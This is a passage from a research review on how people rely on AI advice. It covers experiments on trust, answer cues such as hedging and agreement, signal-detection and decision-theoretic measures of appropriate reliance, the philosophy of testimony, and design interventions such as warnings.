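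Trust therefore explained more than style, but the researchers kept the facts, figures and recommendation the same in all three versions, and real advice varies much more. The link with trust is also odd, because fewer than a quarter of the ratings were for advice labelled as coming from AI. People who say they trust AI were apparently also more willing to follow advice that seemed to come from a planner or an online community, or that had no label. Their scores may partly reflect a general willingness to accept advice, or a habit of giving high ratings.

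Adding people's opinions of the advice itself, such as its clarity, safety and overall quality, raised the explained variance from 15% to 83%. This increase is weaker evidence for the importance of features of the individual answer than it appears, because one of the added ratings, "I would trust this advice if I were in X's situation", is nearly the same as the outcome, which was whether people would feel comfortable following the advice.

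Comparing the same person's responses to different pieces of advice is more useful, because general trust in AI can't explain differences within one person. When people trusted a piece of advice more than they usually did, they were also more willing to follow it, by about 0.53 standard deviations for each standard deviation of trust.

#### Used cars

In the car experiment, 240 people first rated their general trust in automated systems. Each then judged whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable. They saw photographs, specifications and advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars.

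Stable differences between people explained almost none of the variation in who judged the prices correctly. This suggests, though only indirectly, that people were about equally ready to follow the AI. Following it more often helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong, but it was right three times out of four, so following ten more answers in every hundred, chosen at random, would have raised a person's accuracy by about five percentage points. People who followed the AI far more than others should therefore have been noticeably more accurate, unless they were also worse at spotting its errors.

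The result for trust was similarly weak. Each additional standard deviation of trust multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 1.05 (95% interval 0.98 to 1.14). If trust increases the following of right and wrong answers equally, the odds of following rise by about 13% per standard deviation, and by at most about a third. In Shaw and Nave's time-limit experiment, the odds of following more than doubled. The difference may be partly because Shaw and Nave measured trust after the task, and because the car buyers also had photographs and specifications to use.

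The researchers also tested a cue by showing some participants whether the AI's two assessments of each car, one from photographs and one from specifications, agreed. When they did, seeing the agreement raised the share of right answers that people followed from 71% to 80%, and the share of wrong answers from 63% to 75%. When the assessments disagreed, seeing the disagreement made almost no difference.

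The agreement cue did not indicate whether the AI was right, because the researchers had selected the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed. Both assessments also came from the same model, so they could easily contain the same mistake. Yet the display raised the odds of following the AI by roughly 65% to 80%. That is more than the highest plausible effect of a one-standard-deviation difference in trust in this experiment, and about the same as the highest plausible effect of a two-standard-deviation difference.

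#### Pension choices

In the pension experiment, neither a treatment involving GPT-4o nor adding a GPT rationale detectably changed how close people ended up to the recommendation. The 4.5% in the table is the share explained by both treatments together with everything measured about the participants, including age, gender, financial literacy, risk tolerance, patience and attitudes to AI. Attitudes to AI can therefore account for only a small part of how far people moved.

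People's first choices were much more informative. For every extra unit of distance between a person's first choice and the recommendation, 0.93 units remained at the end. Much of this is expected, because people who start further away have further to go, but it also suggests that most people stayed close to their first choice.

### Confidence in one's own ability

Ben might reject the chatbot's price for the pen because he is good at arithmetic, and accept its advice on a tax form because he knows nothing about tax. His general trust in AI would be the same in both cases.

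In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch asked 200 people to plan four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before each one, participants rated their confidence in planning it themselves and in AI's information for planning it. They could then request advice that GPT-4 had written in advance, and did so for 81% of the events.

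Each standard deviation of confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of a request by about five, while each standard deviation of self-confidence cut them to about a fifth. The researchers found no interaction between the two, and so no sign that confidence in the AI mattered less among people who were sure of themselves.

Confidence mattered less once people had the advice. Colombatto and colleagues measured reliance as the similarity between the text of each plan and the advice, on a scale from 0 to 1. An increase of one standard deviation in self-confidence lowered the similarity by 0.03, and the same increase in confidence in the AI raised it by 0.02. Most people stayed close to the advice whatever they had thought beforehand, and 53% of the plans scored above 0.8.

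More general attitudes predicted reliance less well. At the end of the experiment, participants rated AI's accuracy and helpfulness in general, among other things. This general rating did not detectably improve predictions of how often they had asked for advice, although their rating of AI's helpfulness in this particular task did. None of the general ratings predicted how closely people had followed the advice. These results are less reliable because participants gave the ratings after the task, but they fit Ajzen and Fishbein's rule that specific attitudes predict specific behaviour.

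People who did without the advice were also more likely to include steps that it left out. The researchers had secretly removed an important step from each piece of advice. That step appeared in 30% of the plans by people who had declined the advice and in 15% of the plans by people who had requested it. In a second experiment, with 300 people, the researchers decided at random who received advice, and removed three steps instead of one. People without advice included 25% of the removed steps, compared with 18% for people with it. The advice still made plans more complete overall, raising the share of steps from a model answer that they included from 44% to 56%.

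In the second experiment, people who were more confident in themselves included more of the missing steps, so their self-confidence was partly justified. Receiving advice raised people's confidence in the AI for that event, but the increase did not clearly carry over to a later event that everyone planned alone.

#### Confidence in a first answer

Self-confidence also predicts whether people change an answer they have already given. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants rated their confidence in a first decision from 0 to 100 before they saw AI advice. Each extra point of confidence lowered the chance that they would change the decision by about half a percentage point, so someone who was 90% sure was about 20 percentage points less likely to change than someone who was 50% sure.

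In the same analysis, each additional year of age lowered the chance of relying on the advice by 0.36 points, or about 11 points for a 30-year age difference. People who scored higher on openness to experience also relied on it less.

Confidence is a good guide only if people tend to be surer when they are right. Salvador (2026), in *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions*, reports an experiment on this by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld, published in *Decision Support Systems* in August 2026. In a money-sharing game, 440 people predicted how much another player had given them, saw an estimate supposedly from an AI, and predicted again. No AI was involved, and the researchers set each estimate above or below the person's first prediction.

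Among people whose confidence matched their accuracy well, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the estimate, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. Confidence made less difference among people for whom it was a poor guide to accuracy.

Participants were less confident after seeing the estimate, and the drop was larger among those who rejected it. Ben could therefore keep his answer of 5 cents and still become less sure of his arithmetic. But the experiment had no group without advice, so people might have become less confident simply because the researchers asked them the same question twice.

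#### Knowing that an adviser is better

People may give their own judgement too much weight even when they know that an adviser is better. The University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes two experiments in which 89 people received advice from seven artificial advisers. The advisers differed in whether they were more or less accurate than the participant, how confident they sounded and how reliable that confidence was. Participants did better with advice than without it, but they improved less than they could have, and this shortfall was largest with the best advisers.

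The researchers think people had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser in general to a particular decision. According to the University of Milano-Bicocca, people too often accept that the adviser knows more on average, "but not in this particular case". The problem persisted even when participants were told how good they and the adviser were.

This may be one reason general trust predicts single decisions so poorly. Ben could sincerely agree that chatbots know more than he does and still overrule this one about the pen. He could keep overruling answers without changing his opinion of chatbots.

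### Agreement with the user's view

Agreement between a reader's first guess and the AI's answer depends on both, so it is hard to classify as a trait of the reader or a feature of the answer. If Ana first guessed 10 cents and Ben guessed 5, an AI answer of 10 cents confirms Ana's guess and contradicts Ben's.

People can also agree on a decision without agreeing on the reasons for it. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home to prepare for a work presentation.

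For someone who put caring for others above achievement, the replies were along these lines:

- The fully aligned adviser recommended the party, because being there shows that you care.
- The decision-aligned adviser also recommended the party, but because it would strengthen your reputation.
- The reason-aligned adviser recommended staying at home, because you can only sustain a friendship if you don't overextend yourself.

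For each dilemma, participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. They picked the reason-aligned adviser 40% of the time, the fully aligned one 31% and the decision-aligned one 29%. So participants did not simply prefer an adviser that agreed with them. Park and colleagues suggest that they appreciated an alternative that still appealed to their values.

That explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire. Someone who cares a lot about friends might still have planned to skip the party, in which case the reason-aligned adviser would have agreed with their decision. The dilemmas also had no right answer, and choosing an adviser isn't the same as following its advice.

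The preference faded when participants considered the same advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or replying to a hostile comment. The gap between the fully aligned and reason-aligned advisers moved by 13 percentage points in favour of the fully aligned one, and no adviser was a clear favourite. For these tasks, participants could also refuse to use any of the advisers, and did so in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf.

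The same people considered the same six situations and advisers for both consulting and acting, so differences in general trust can't explain why refusals rose from 12% for consulting to 38% for acting. People seem to require more of an AI system when they give up more control. People whose questionnaire answers showed stronger priorities among their values were also more likely to refuse advice or a draft, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

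### Access to an answer, and money for being right

Comparing general trust with cues also leaves out the effect of seeing an AI answer at all. Marcoccia and colleagues tested this with six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, was nearly always wrong. The table counts both "I don't know" and blank answers as declining.

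In half of the groups in experiments 2 to 4, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents and declining to answer cost nothing. Participants with AI could choose whether to see its answer, except in experiment 4, where it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy? | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
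| 1a (314 people) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (310 people) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Access to AI lowered the share of questions that people declined by between 16 and 41 percentage points. Payment raised that share by no more than 9 points in any comparison. The researchers had expected payment to raise it, but by less when AI was available. They found no reliable sign of that difference in any of the three experiments that tested it.

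Payment improved accuracy more. With AI available, it raised the share of right answers by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments, though people remained well below the accuracy of those without AI. Payment helped partly because people asked the AI less often. Requests fell from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in experiment 2, and from 5.3 to 4.5 in experiment 3. In experiment 4, people couldn't avoid seeing the AI's answer, but payment still improved their accuracy, so they must have rejected that answer more often.

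Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, differences in general trust are unlikely to explain these results. But people may still be tempted to use an available answer partly because most of them expect an AI to be right. The experiments weren't designed to separate this kind of trust from other explanations, such as the answer's fluency.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since the tool was almost always wrong. But participants had no easy way of knowing that. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three models failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others, so someone used to models like these had good reason to expect a right answer. Without payment, participants also lost nothing by answering wrongly. They relied on the tool too much,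 but for many of them that may have been a reasonable choice.

The rise in confidence is harder to justify. In experiment 2, the only one that measured it, unpaid participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Soleimanof and Neufeld seem to have found the opposite, likely because their participants had already committed to a prediction, which the supposed AI then contradicted. Most people asked about the colour of a cartoon turtle have no answer in mind. AI advice may therefore raise confidence when people have no answer of their own, but lower it when it contradicts one they have already given.

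### Does general trust change how strongly cues work?

General trust could affect how much attention people pay to a cue, so the two are not necessarily competing explanations of reliance. There is little direct evidence on this, and none of it is decisive.

The financial advice study tested a related question, whether people's traits changed how much weight they gave to their own judgements of the advice, such as how safe it seemed. It found no reliable effect of this kind for general trust in AI, but it did find one for trust in other people. A rise of one standard deviation in concern about safety lowered trust in the advice by about 0.18 standard deviations among people who were fairly distrustful of others, and by about 0.07 among people who were fairly trusting.

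The study's result for AI trust does not support the idea that people who trust AI most take the least notice of warning signs, as they would if general trust in AI worked like trust in people. The result also concerned readers' judgements of safety, not a feature the researchers had added to the text, and the outcome was again what people said.

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) uses a design better suited to the question. The researchers showed people messages about language models in general, rather than only measuring attitudes, and tested whether the messages changed how people responded to the correctness and consistency of a model's explanations. They describe the effects on reliance as "nuanced", which is weaker than a clear interaction. The messages may also have changed what people thought language models are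 like without changing how much they trusted the models.

*Personalized to Persuade* tested whether style works by raising trust, and *Learning to Trust* studied the effects of feedback, so they don't answer the question either.

A proper test is feasible. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that each standard deviation of general trust weakens the effect of a hedge by 0.2 log-odds. If every participant read ten plain answers and ten hedged ones, researchers would need about 160 people for an 80% chance of detecting the interaction. They would need about 400 if each participant read only four of each, as in Kim and colleagues' hedging experiment. Both numbers would have to be higher if people also differ in their response to hedges for reasons unrelated to trust, as they surely do. Still, Marcoccia and colleagues recruited more than 800 people for each of their last three experiments.

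## What should reliance depend on, and how can it be measured?

Reliance should depend on both a system's track record and the cues in its answers. The track record gives a starting probability that an answer is right, and each cue should raise or lower that probability depending on how well the cue predicts correctness. General trust in AI can stand in for a track record when a person knows nothing about a particular system, but it can't help them tell which of that system's answers are wrong.

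### Adjusting a track record for a cue

Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of Ana's questions right, while Ana alone gets 70%. If nothing distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones, she should follow them all. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that when an AI's errors are random, with no pattern a person could detect, people should always follow it if it does better than they do on average, and never if it does worse. Judging each answer separately helps only if the errors have a pattern.

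Now suppose confident wording is a clue that the chatbot's answer is right. The table shows what Ana could infer from a weak clue and from a strong one, given 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong.

| | Weak cue | Strong cue |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers with confident wording | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers with confident wording | 80% | 40% |
| Chance that a confident answer is right | 72 of 88, or 0.82 | 72 of 80, or 0.90 |
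| Chance that a hedged answer is right | 8 of 12, or 0.67 | 8 of 20, or 0.40 |

The weak cue barely improves Ana's results. If she follows the confident answers and uses her own judgement for the 12 hedged ones, she can expect to get 72 + 0.7 × 12 = 80.4 right, compared with 80 if she follows every answer. With the strong cue, she can expect to get 72 + 0.7 × 20 = 86 right.

These sums use 70% as Ana's accuracy even when the chatbot hedges. That may be too high, because questions that are hard for a chatbot may be hard for her too. If she got only 40% of them right, her own answers would be no better than the hedged ones, and the strong cue would help only by leading her to look for the answer elsewhere.

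The calculation behind the table is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the cue = odds before × (share of right answers with the cue / share of wrong answers with the cue)

A track record of 80% means the odds that an answer is correct are 4 to 1. If confident wording is the weak cue, it multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises them to 4.5 to 1 (a probability of 0.82). If it is the strong cue, it multiplies them by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, which raises them to 9 to 1 (a probability of 0.90).

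The right response to the same cue can differ between systems. With the strong cue, a confident answer from a chatbot that is right half the time has a 69% chance of being right, so Ana would do about as well alone. A hedged answer from a chatbot that is right 95% of the time has a 76% chance of being right, so she should follow it.

Hedges in ordinary answers seem to be a fairly weak cue to whether the answer is correct. At the hedging rates Sadi and colleagues found, a chatbot with 80% accuracy would be right in 83% of its unhedged answers and 64% of its hedged ones.

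### The cues people use and the cues that work

People can't see directly whether an answer is right, so they judge it from cues. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates how well a cue predicts the truth from how much people's judgements depend on it. People judge well when they give the most weight to the cues that best predict the truth.

Schlicker and Langer (2021), in *Towards Warranted Trust*, apply this model to AI. They combine it with the Realistic Accuracy Model, which David Funder, the psychologist who defended traits in the person-situation debate, proposed for judgements of personality. An accurate judgement then depends on four conditions, and *Trust in AI* (2024) assigns relevance and availability to the system and detection and utilization to the user:

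- Relevance means that the cue is related to correctness, so that it has some validity.
- Availability means that the reader has access to the cue. A model's internal probability for its answer usually fails here, because the chatbot doesn't display it.
- Detection means that the reader notices the cue. The faulty subtraction in the pen reply was there for Ana to see, but she missed the fault.
- Utilization means that the reader interprets the cue correctly. Someone who sees a link and assumes that the page supports the answer has noticed the cue but misread it.

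People can give weight to a cue with no validity, as participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did when the AI's two assessments of a car agreed. They can also neglect a valid cue, as many of Kim and colleagues' participants did when an explanation contradicted itself.

Some cues are easy to add to content of any quality. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) gives the example of a page with many hyperlinks, which readers may take as a sign of thoroughness, and notes that malicious websites can exploit such cues. A cue can therefore become a less valid sign of quality once developers or fraudsters learn that it persuades people.

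A person's general trust in AI may come from cues that other people have interpreted. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) describes how a person assesses a system from its cues and how such assessments spread. Ana's high opinion of chatbots could come partly from friends who were impressed by fluent answers and never checked them.

### Acceptance threshold and discrimination

Signal detection theory can measure a person's discrimination, or ability to tell good AI answers from bad ones, separately from their overall readiness to follow AI. Psychologists use the theory for tasks such as spotting a faint light, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to spotting inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

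The theory assumes that every answer strikes a person as more or less convincing. Right answers are more convincing on average, but the two kinds overlap. The person follows any answer that is more convincing than their acceptance threshold. A discrimination score called d-prime measures how far apart right and wrong answers are, on average, in standard deviations of convincingness:

d-prime = z(share of right answers followed) − z(share of wrong answers followed)

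The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d-prime of 0 means the person follows right and wrong answers equally often.

In the laboratory experiment by Shaw and Nave, people followed 92.7% of the right answers they saw and 79.8% of the wrong ones. The steps are:

1. z(0.927) = 1.45
2. z(0.798) = 0.83
3. d-prime = 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62

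If someone with this score saw one right answer and one wrong one, the right one would seem more convincing about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure is rough because it comes from the group's combined rates, and combining people with different thresholds usually gives a lower score than most of them would have individually.

When scores are calculated for individuals, a person who follows every right answer has a share of 100%, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can identify AI teammates, avoids this by adding 0.5 to the number of positive responses and 1 to the number of cases before calculating each share. With only a few answers per person, such corrections can change the score a good deal.

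General trust should mainly change people's threshold for accepting an answer, because more trust makes both right and wrong answers easier to accept. Suppose a campaign made Shaw and Nave's participants wary enough to follow only 50% of the wrong answers. If their d-prime, which measures how well they tell right answers from wrong ones, stayed at 0.62, they would also follow only 73% of the right answers. To reject half the wrong answers and still follow 92.7% of the right ones, they would need a d-prime of 1.45.

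Either a valid cue or more effort can raise d-prime. In Shaw and Nave's payment experiment, the rates give a d-prime of about 0.3 for people without payment or feedback and about 1.2 for people with both. The assistant worked the same way in both groups, so the group with payment and feedback probably checked the answers more carefully. General trust could also affect discrimination indirectly, if people who trust AI check less.

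Trust can also be too high or too low for a particular system. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) measures trust in a warning system by how much its output changes the evidence a person needs before responding. For example, an inspector who trusts an alarm needs little further evidence to report a fault when it sounds, and much more when it is silent. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) calculates the best gap between these two evidence thresholds. This best gap depends on the alarm's validity and is zero if the alarm is uninformative. An inspector who trusts a poor alarm too much can do worse with it than without it.

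#### Ten data sets with a high threshold

In other studies, people have been about as poor as Shaw and Nave's participants at telling right AI advice from wrong, but far less ready to follow it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten data sets with more than 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and misleading headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with people's first answers and was right, they switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong and their first answer was right, they switched 20% of the time.

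These rates give a d-prime of about 0.43, not far below the 0.62 from the puzzles. The acceptance thresholds differ much more. In signal detection theory, the threshold is c, the negative of the average of the two z values. It is about −1.14 for the puzzles, where people were very ready to follow the AI, and about +0.63 for the ten data sets, where they were reluctant.

Part of this difference comes from which cases the researchers counted. Berger and colleagues included only cases where the AI contradicted a person's first answer, whereas Shaw and Nave's rates include people who already agreed with the AI or had no answer in mind.

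In Berger and colleagues' model, people should set their threshold to favour accepting advice when the AI is more accurate than they are, and rejecting it when the AI is less accurate. In a task on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so taking more advice would have helped a lot. In judging whether book reviews were positive, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. Their threshold was already close to neutral, so to improve much they needed to get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

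A better score therefore doesn't prove better discrimination. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of correct decisions to follow or override the advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. The AI was right for three-quarters of the cars, so people could improve their score just by following it more often. Berger and colleagues likewise found no clear overall pattern of explanations improving discrimination.

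### Measuring appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues also count only cases where the AI contradicts a person's first answer. They use two measures:

relative AI reliance = times a person switched to the AI's right answer / times the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times a person kept their own right answer / times the person was first right and the AI was wrong

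In the experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, first alone and then with AI advice. Some also saw which words had most influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without these explanations and 38.9% with them, while relative self-reliance was 71.9% without them and 69.5% with them. A perfect score on either measure is 100%. Ratings of trust in the AI were almost the same in both groups (4.45 and 4.40 out of 7), so the explanations changed what people did without a matching change in reported trust.

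Without explanations, people switched to 29.6% of the right advice and 28.1% of the wrong advice, so they kept their own answers most of the time whether or not the AI was right. Their d-prime was only 0.04, which suggests that they could barely tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 71.9% of wrong advice that people rejected as a sign that they could recognise it. With explanations, d-prime was about 0.23, but a rough calculation from the published tests suggests that chance could explain the improvement.

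Explanations can also raise one measure and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. People seem to have lowered their threshold for accepting advice, since they accepted more of both the right and the wrong advice.

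#### Separating how much people rely from when they rely

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether each answer turned out to be right, because a person can make the best decision the available information allows and still be unlucky. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly distinguishes judging reliance by its outcome from judging the strategy behind it.

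Guo and colleagues define a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements with the AI in which the person chooses the AI's answer. They compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how likely each answer is to be right. They divide the person's shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong questions.

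Suppose Ana, Ben and a careful reader each answer 100 yes/no questions and give the same first answers. The AI disagrees with them on 40 questions and is right on 24 of those. Its wording is the only useful clue to whether it is right. The AI is right in 20 of its 24 confident answers and 4 of its 16 hedged ones. The careful reader follows every confident answer and no hedged one, as the ideal decision-maker would.

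| | Ana | Ben | Careful reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers followed, of 24 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Wrong AI answers followed, of 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Relative self-reliance | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Reliance level | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Right final answers, of 40 | 24 | 24 | 32 |
| Reliance loss, in answers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination loss, in answers | 4 | 8 | 0 |

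To find Ana's losses, imagine someone who follows 32 answers, as she does, but chooses them as well as possible. This person follows all 24 confident answers and 8 of the hedged ones, and can expect 20 + 2 + 6 = 28 right answers. The 6 come from the hedged answers they reject. Ana's reliance loss is 32 − 28 = 4, and her discrimination loss is 28 − 24 = 4. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the 8 answers that the ideal decision-maker gains over always following the AI, which makes each loss 0.5.)

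Ana and Ben get the same number right for different reasons. Ben follows the AI as often as he should but on the wrong occasions, so changing his overall trust could not help him. Schemmer and colleagues' measures show that he both rejects correct advice and accepts wrong advice. The measures don't show how much better he could have done, since even the careful reader scores only 83% and 75%.

Reliance loss does not measure what Ana would gain by becoming warier. If she rejected 8 more answers, chosen at random from the 32 she follows, she would on average lose 5 right answers and avoid 3 wrong ones, so her expected score would fall from 24 to 22. Following fewer answers would help her only if she could reject more wrong answers than right ones.

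Guo and colleagues applied their method to the law-school logic questions from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, in which explanations had appeared to cause over-reliance. People followed the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions.

The ideal is hard to calculate for real questions because each question may be unique. Guo and colleagues' main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker could have known the observed outcomes, which can exaggerate how much better people could have done. They reached the same conclusions when they grouped similar cases instead. Raees and Papangelis identify three main ways to measure appropriate reliance and find little research on how valid these are across fields.

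### Reasons to believe, or a default right?

Bayes' rule requires a starting probability, even for a source people know nothing about. Philosophers have long debated what that starting point should be for testimony, meaning what other people tell us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes three main positions: reductionism, non-reductionism and hybrid views that combine parts of both.

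Reductionists, including Elizabeth Fricker, hold that a listener needs positive reasons to think testimony is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Non-reductionists, including C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge, hold that people have a right to believe what others tell them unless they have reason to doubt it. Metanexus' *The Epistemology of Testimony* explains that Coady considers testimony a basic source of knowledge, in many respects on a par with perception and memory.

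Critics of a default right to believe what others say object that it permits gullibility, since it would allow someone to believe an anonymous blogger just because nothing seemed wrong. Others object to requiring reasons because people often lack them. A traveller who asks a stranger for directions seems justified in believing the reply, and young children learn from their parents before they can check whether their parents are reliable. Some reductionists respond that the context gives the traveller reasons. One hybrid view requires reasons from adults but not from young children.

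Reductionists also disagree about what the reasons should support. Global reductionists ask for evidence that testimony in general is reliable, while local reductionists ask for evidence about this speaker on this occasion. For chatbots, a global reductionist would need to justify general trust in AI, while a local reductionist would need a track record on similar questions and valid cues. Fricker objects to the global view because people are very reliable on some subjects and not on others, so a single figure for all testimony is of little use. The objection applies strongly to AI, since a chatbot's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its accuracy on a particular subject such as tax law.

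But the local view can require more skill than people have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence from social psychology that people are poor at recognising false testimony, though some researchers dispute this. If justified belief requires that skill, people have far fewer justified beliefs than they suppose. Low d-primes raise the same problem for the view that people should judge each AI answer on its merits.

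The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid gave an argument for a default right that is hard to extend to chatbots. He thought people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, with some sense of when not to believe them. A chatbot's reliability depends instead on how its developers trained it. That training may make it more reliable than a stranger on many subjects, but showing this takes evidence from its track record.

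Even a default right might not excuse Ana, because some non-reductionists add that hearers must stay alert for reasons to doubt. The pen reply contained such a reason, and she would have found it by adding two prices. Ben could satisfy both sides by checking the sum, which would give him evidence that didn't depend on the chatbot's word.

### Laboratory error rates

Following almost all of an AI's answers may be more reasonable in ordinary life than in an experiment, because researchers often have the AI err far more often than many deployed systems do. Shaw and Nave, whose assistant gave wrong answers about half the time, write that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best policy.

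Rejecting answers at the same rates can raise accuracy in the laboratory but lower it elsewhere, depending on how often the assistant is right. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected 7.3% of the right answers and 20.2% of the wrong ones. If the assistant is right 50% of the time, someone who rejects answers at these rates gets up to 56 of 100 right, compared with 50 for someone who accepts them all. If it is right 90% of the time, they get at most 85 or 86 right, compared with 90. Accepting every answer is better once the assistant is right more than about 73% of the time. However, people might reject fewer answers from a more accurate assistant.

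The hotel-review experiment has the same limitation. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was 86% accurate, but they selected the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong, and they didn't tell participants its accuracy rate. With its advice, people were right on 54% to 56% of these reviews. On an ordinary mix of reviews, they would have been right about 86% of the time by following every recommendation.

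Researchers need to include many AI errors to measure how people respond to wrong answers. But Berger and colleagues' data, in which the AI was right 77% of the time, suggest that rejecting good advice can be the bigger problem. Per 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted people about 21 times and wrongly contradicted them about 13 times. At the reported rates, people ended up right in roughly 17 or 18 of these 34 disagreements, but they would have been right in about 21 if they had always followed the AI.

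The objection is weaker against findings about discrimination. In signal detection theory, the measure of discrimination, d-prime, doesn't depend on how many of the answers are wrong, so a low d-prime in the laboratory is still evidence that people struggle to tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination could be even worse in ordinary use if people who rarely meet errors stop looking for them.

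High average accuracy also doesn't make every answer safe to accept. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time overall may be right much less often on the unusual questions that people can't answer themselves, and some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose checking an answer takes five minutes and reveals any error. Checking every answer would take 100 minutes per error found, which is too long for film trivia but reasonable for a child's medicine. If the chatbot's hedges were as informative as the strong cue in Ana's example, checking only the hedged answers would find three of every five errors and take about 21 minutes per error found.

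## Which design changes reduce over-reliance without reducing useful reliance?

The most promising changes make answers easier to check, because checking can help users reject wrong answers while still accepting right ones. General warnings and short lessons about AI are easier to add, but in some experiments they also made people less likely to accept right answers. Explanations that vary with a user's trust have worked in small experiments where users rated their trust after every answer.

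Suppose Ana and Ben have each taken a cold medicine, and each asks a chatbot whether they can add two paracetamol tablets (acetaminophen in the United States) for a headache. Both get the same fluent reply: "Yes. Cold medicines treat congestion and paracetamol treats pain, so you can take both." Ben's cold medicine contains only a decongestant, so the answer is right for him. Ana's already contains paracetamol, as many do, so she could take too much. A good design change would lead Ana to reject the answer while Ben still accepts it.

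Developers can try to change what people think of AI, what the answer looks like or how people decide. They can also adapt the answer to each user's trust. They need to measure separately how often people follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones, because people can improve their overall score just by following a mostly accurate system more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, for example, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice with one version of the interface, and 77.4% and 64.6% with another.

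### Warnings

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a warning can weaken a chatbot's influence without lowering trust in AI. In the study, 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to change their minds. Some first read a short notice that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Such warnings cut the average shift in opinion by about 48% (95% interval 37% to 60%), though the absolute effect was small, about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

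Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which chance could easily explain, so the warning doesn't seem to have worked by changing people's general attitude toward AI. It may have made them suspicious of the chatbot's motives in that one conversation. But telling people about a motive doesn't always protect them. In the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, people followed a bank's chatbot about as often as a neutral one, even after learning that the bank could profit.

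The political chatbot argued for one side of questions that have no agreed right answer, so the experiments can't show whether warned people would also resist accurate arguments. Orchinik and Rand identify this as a question for future research.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured responses to good and bad advice separately. They asked 400 people to answer two logic questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate how many beans were in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, all the advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

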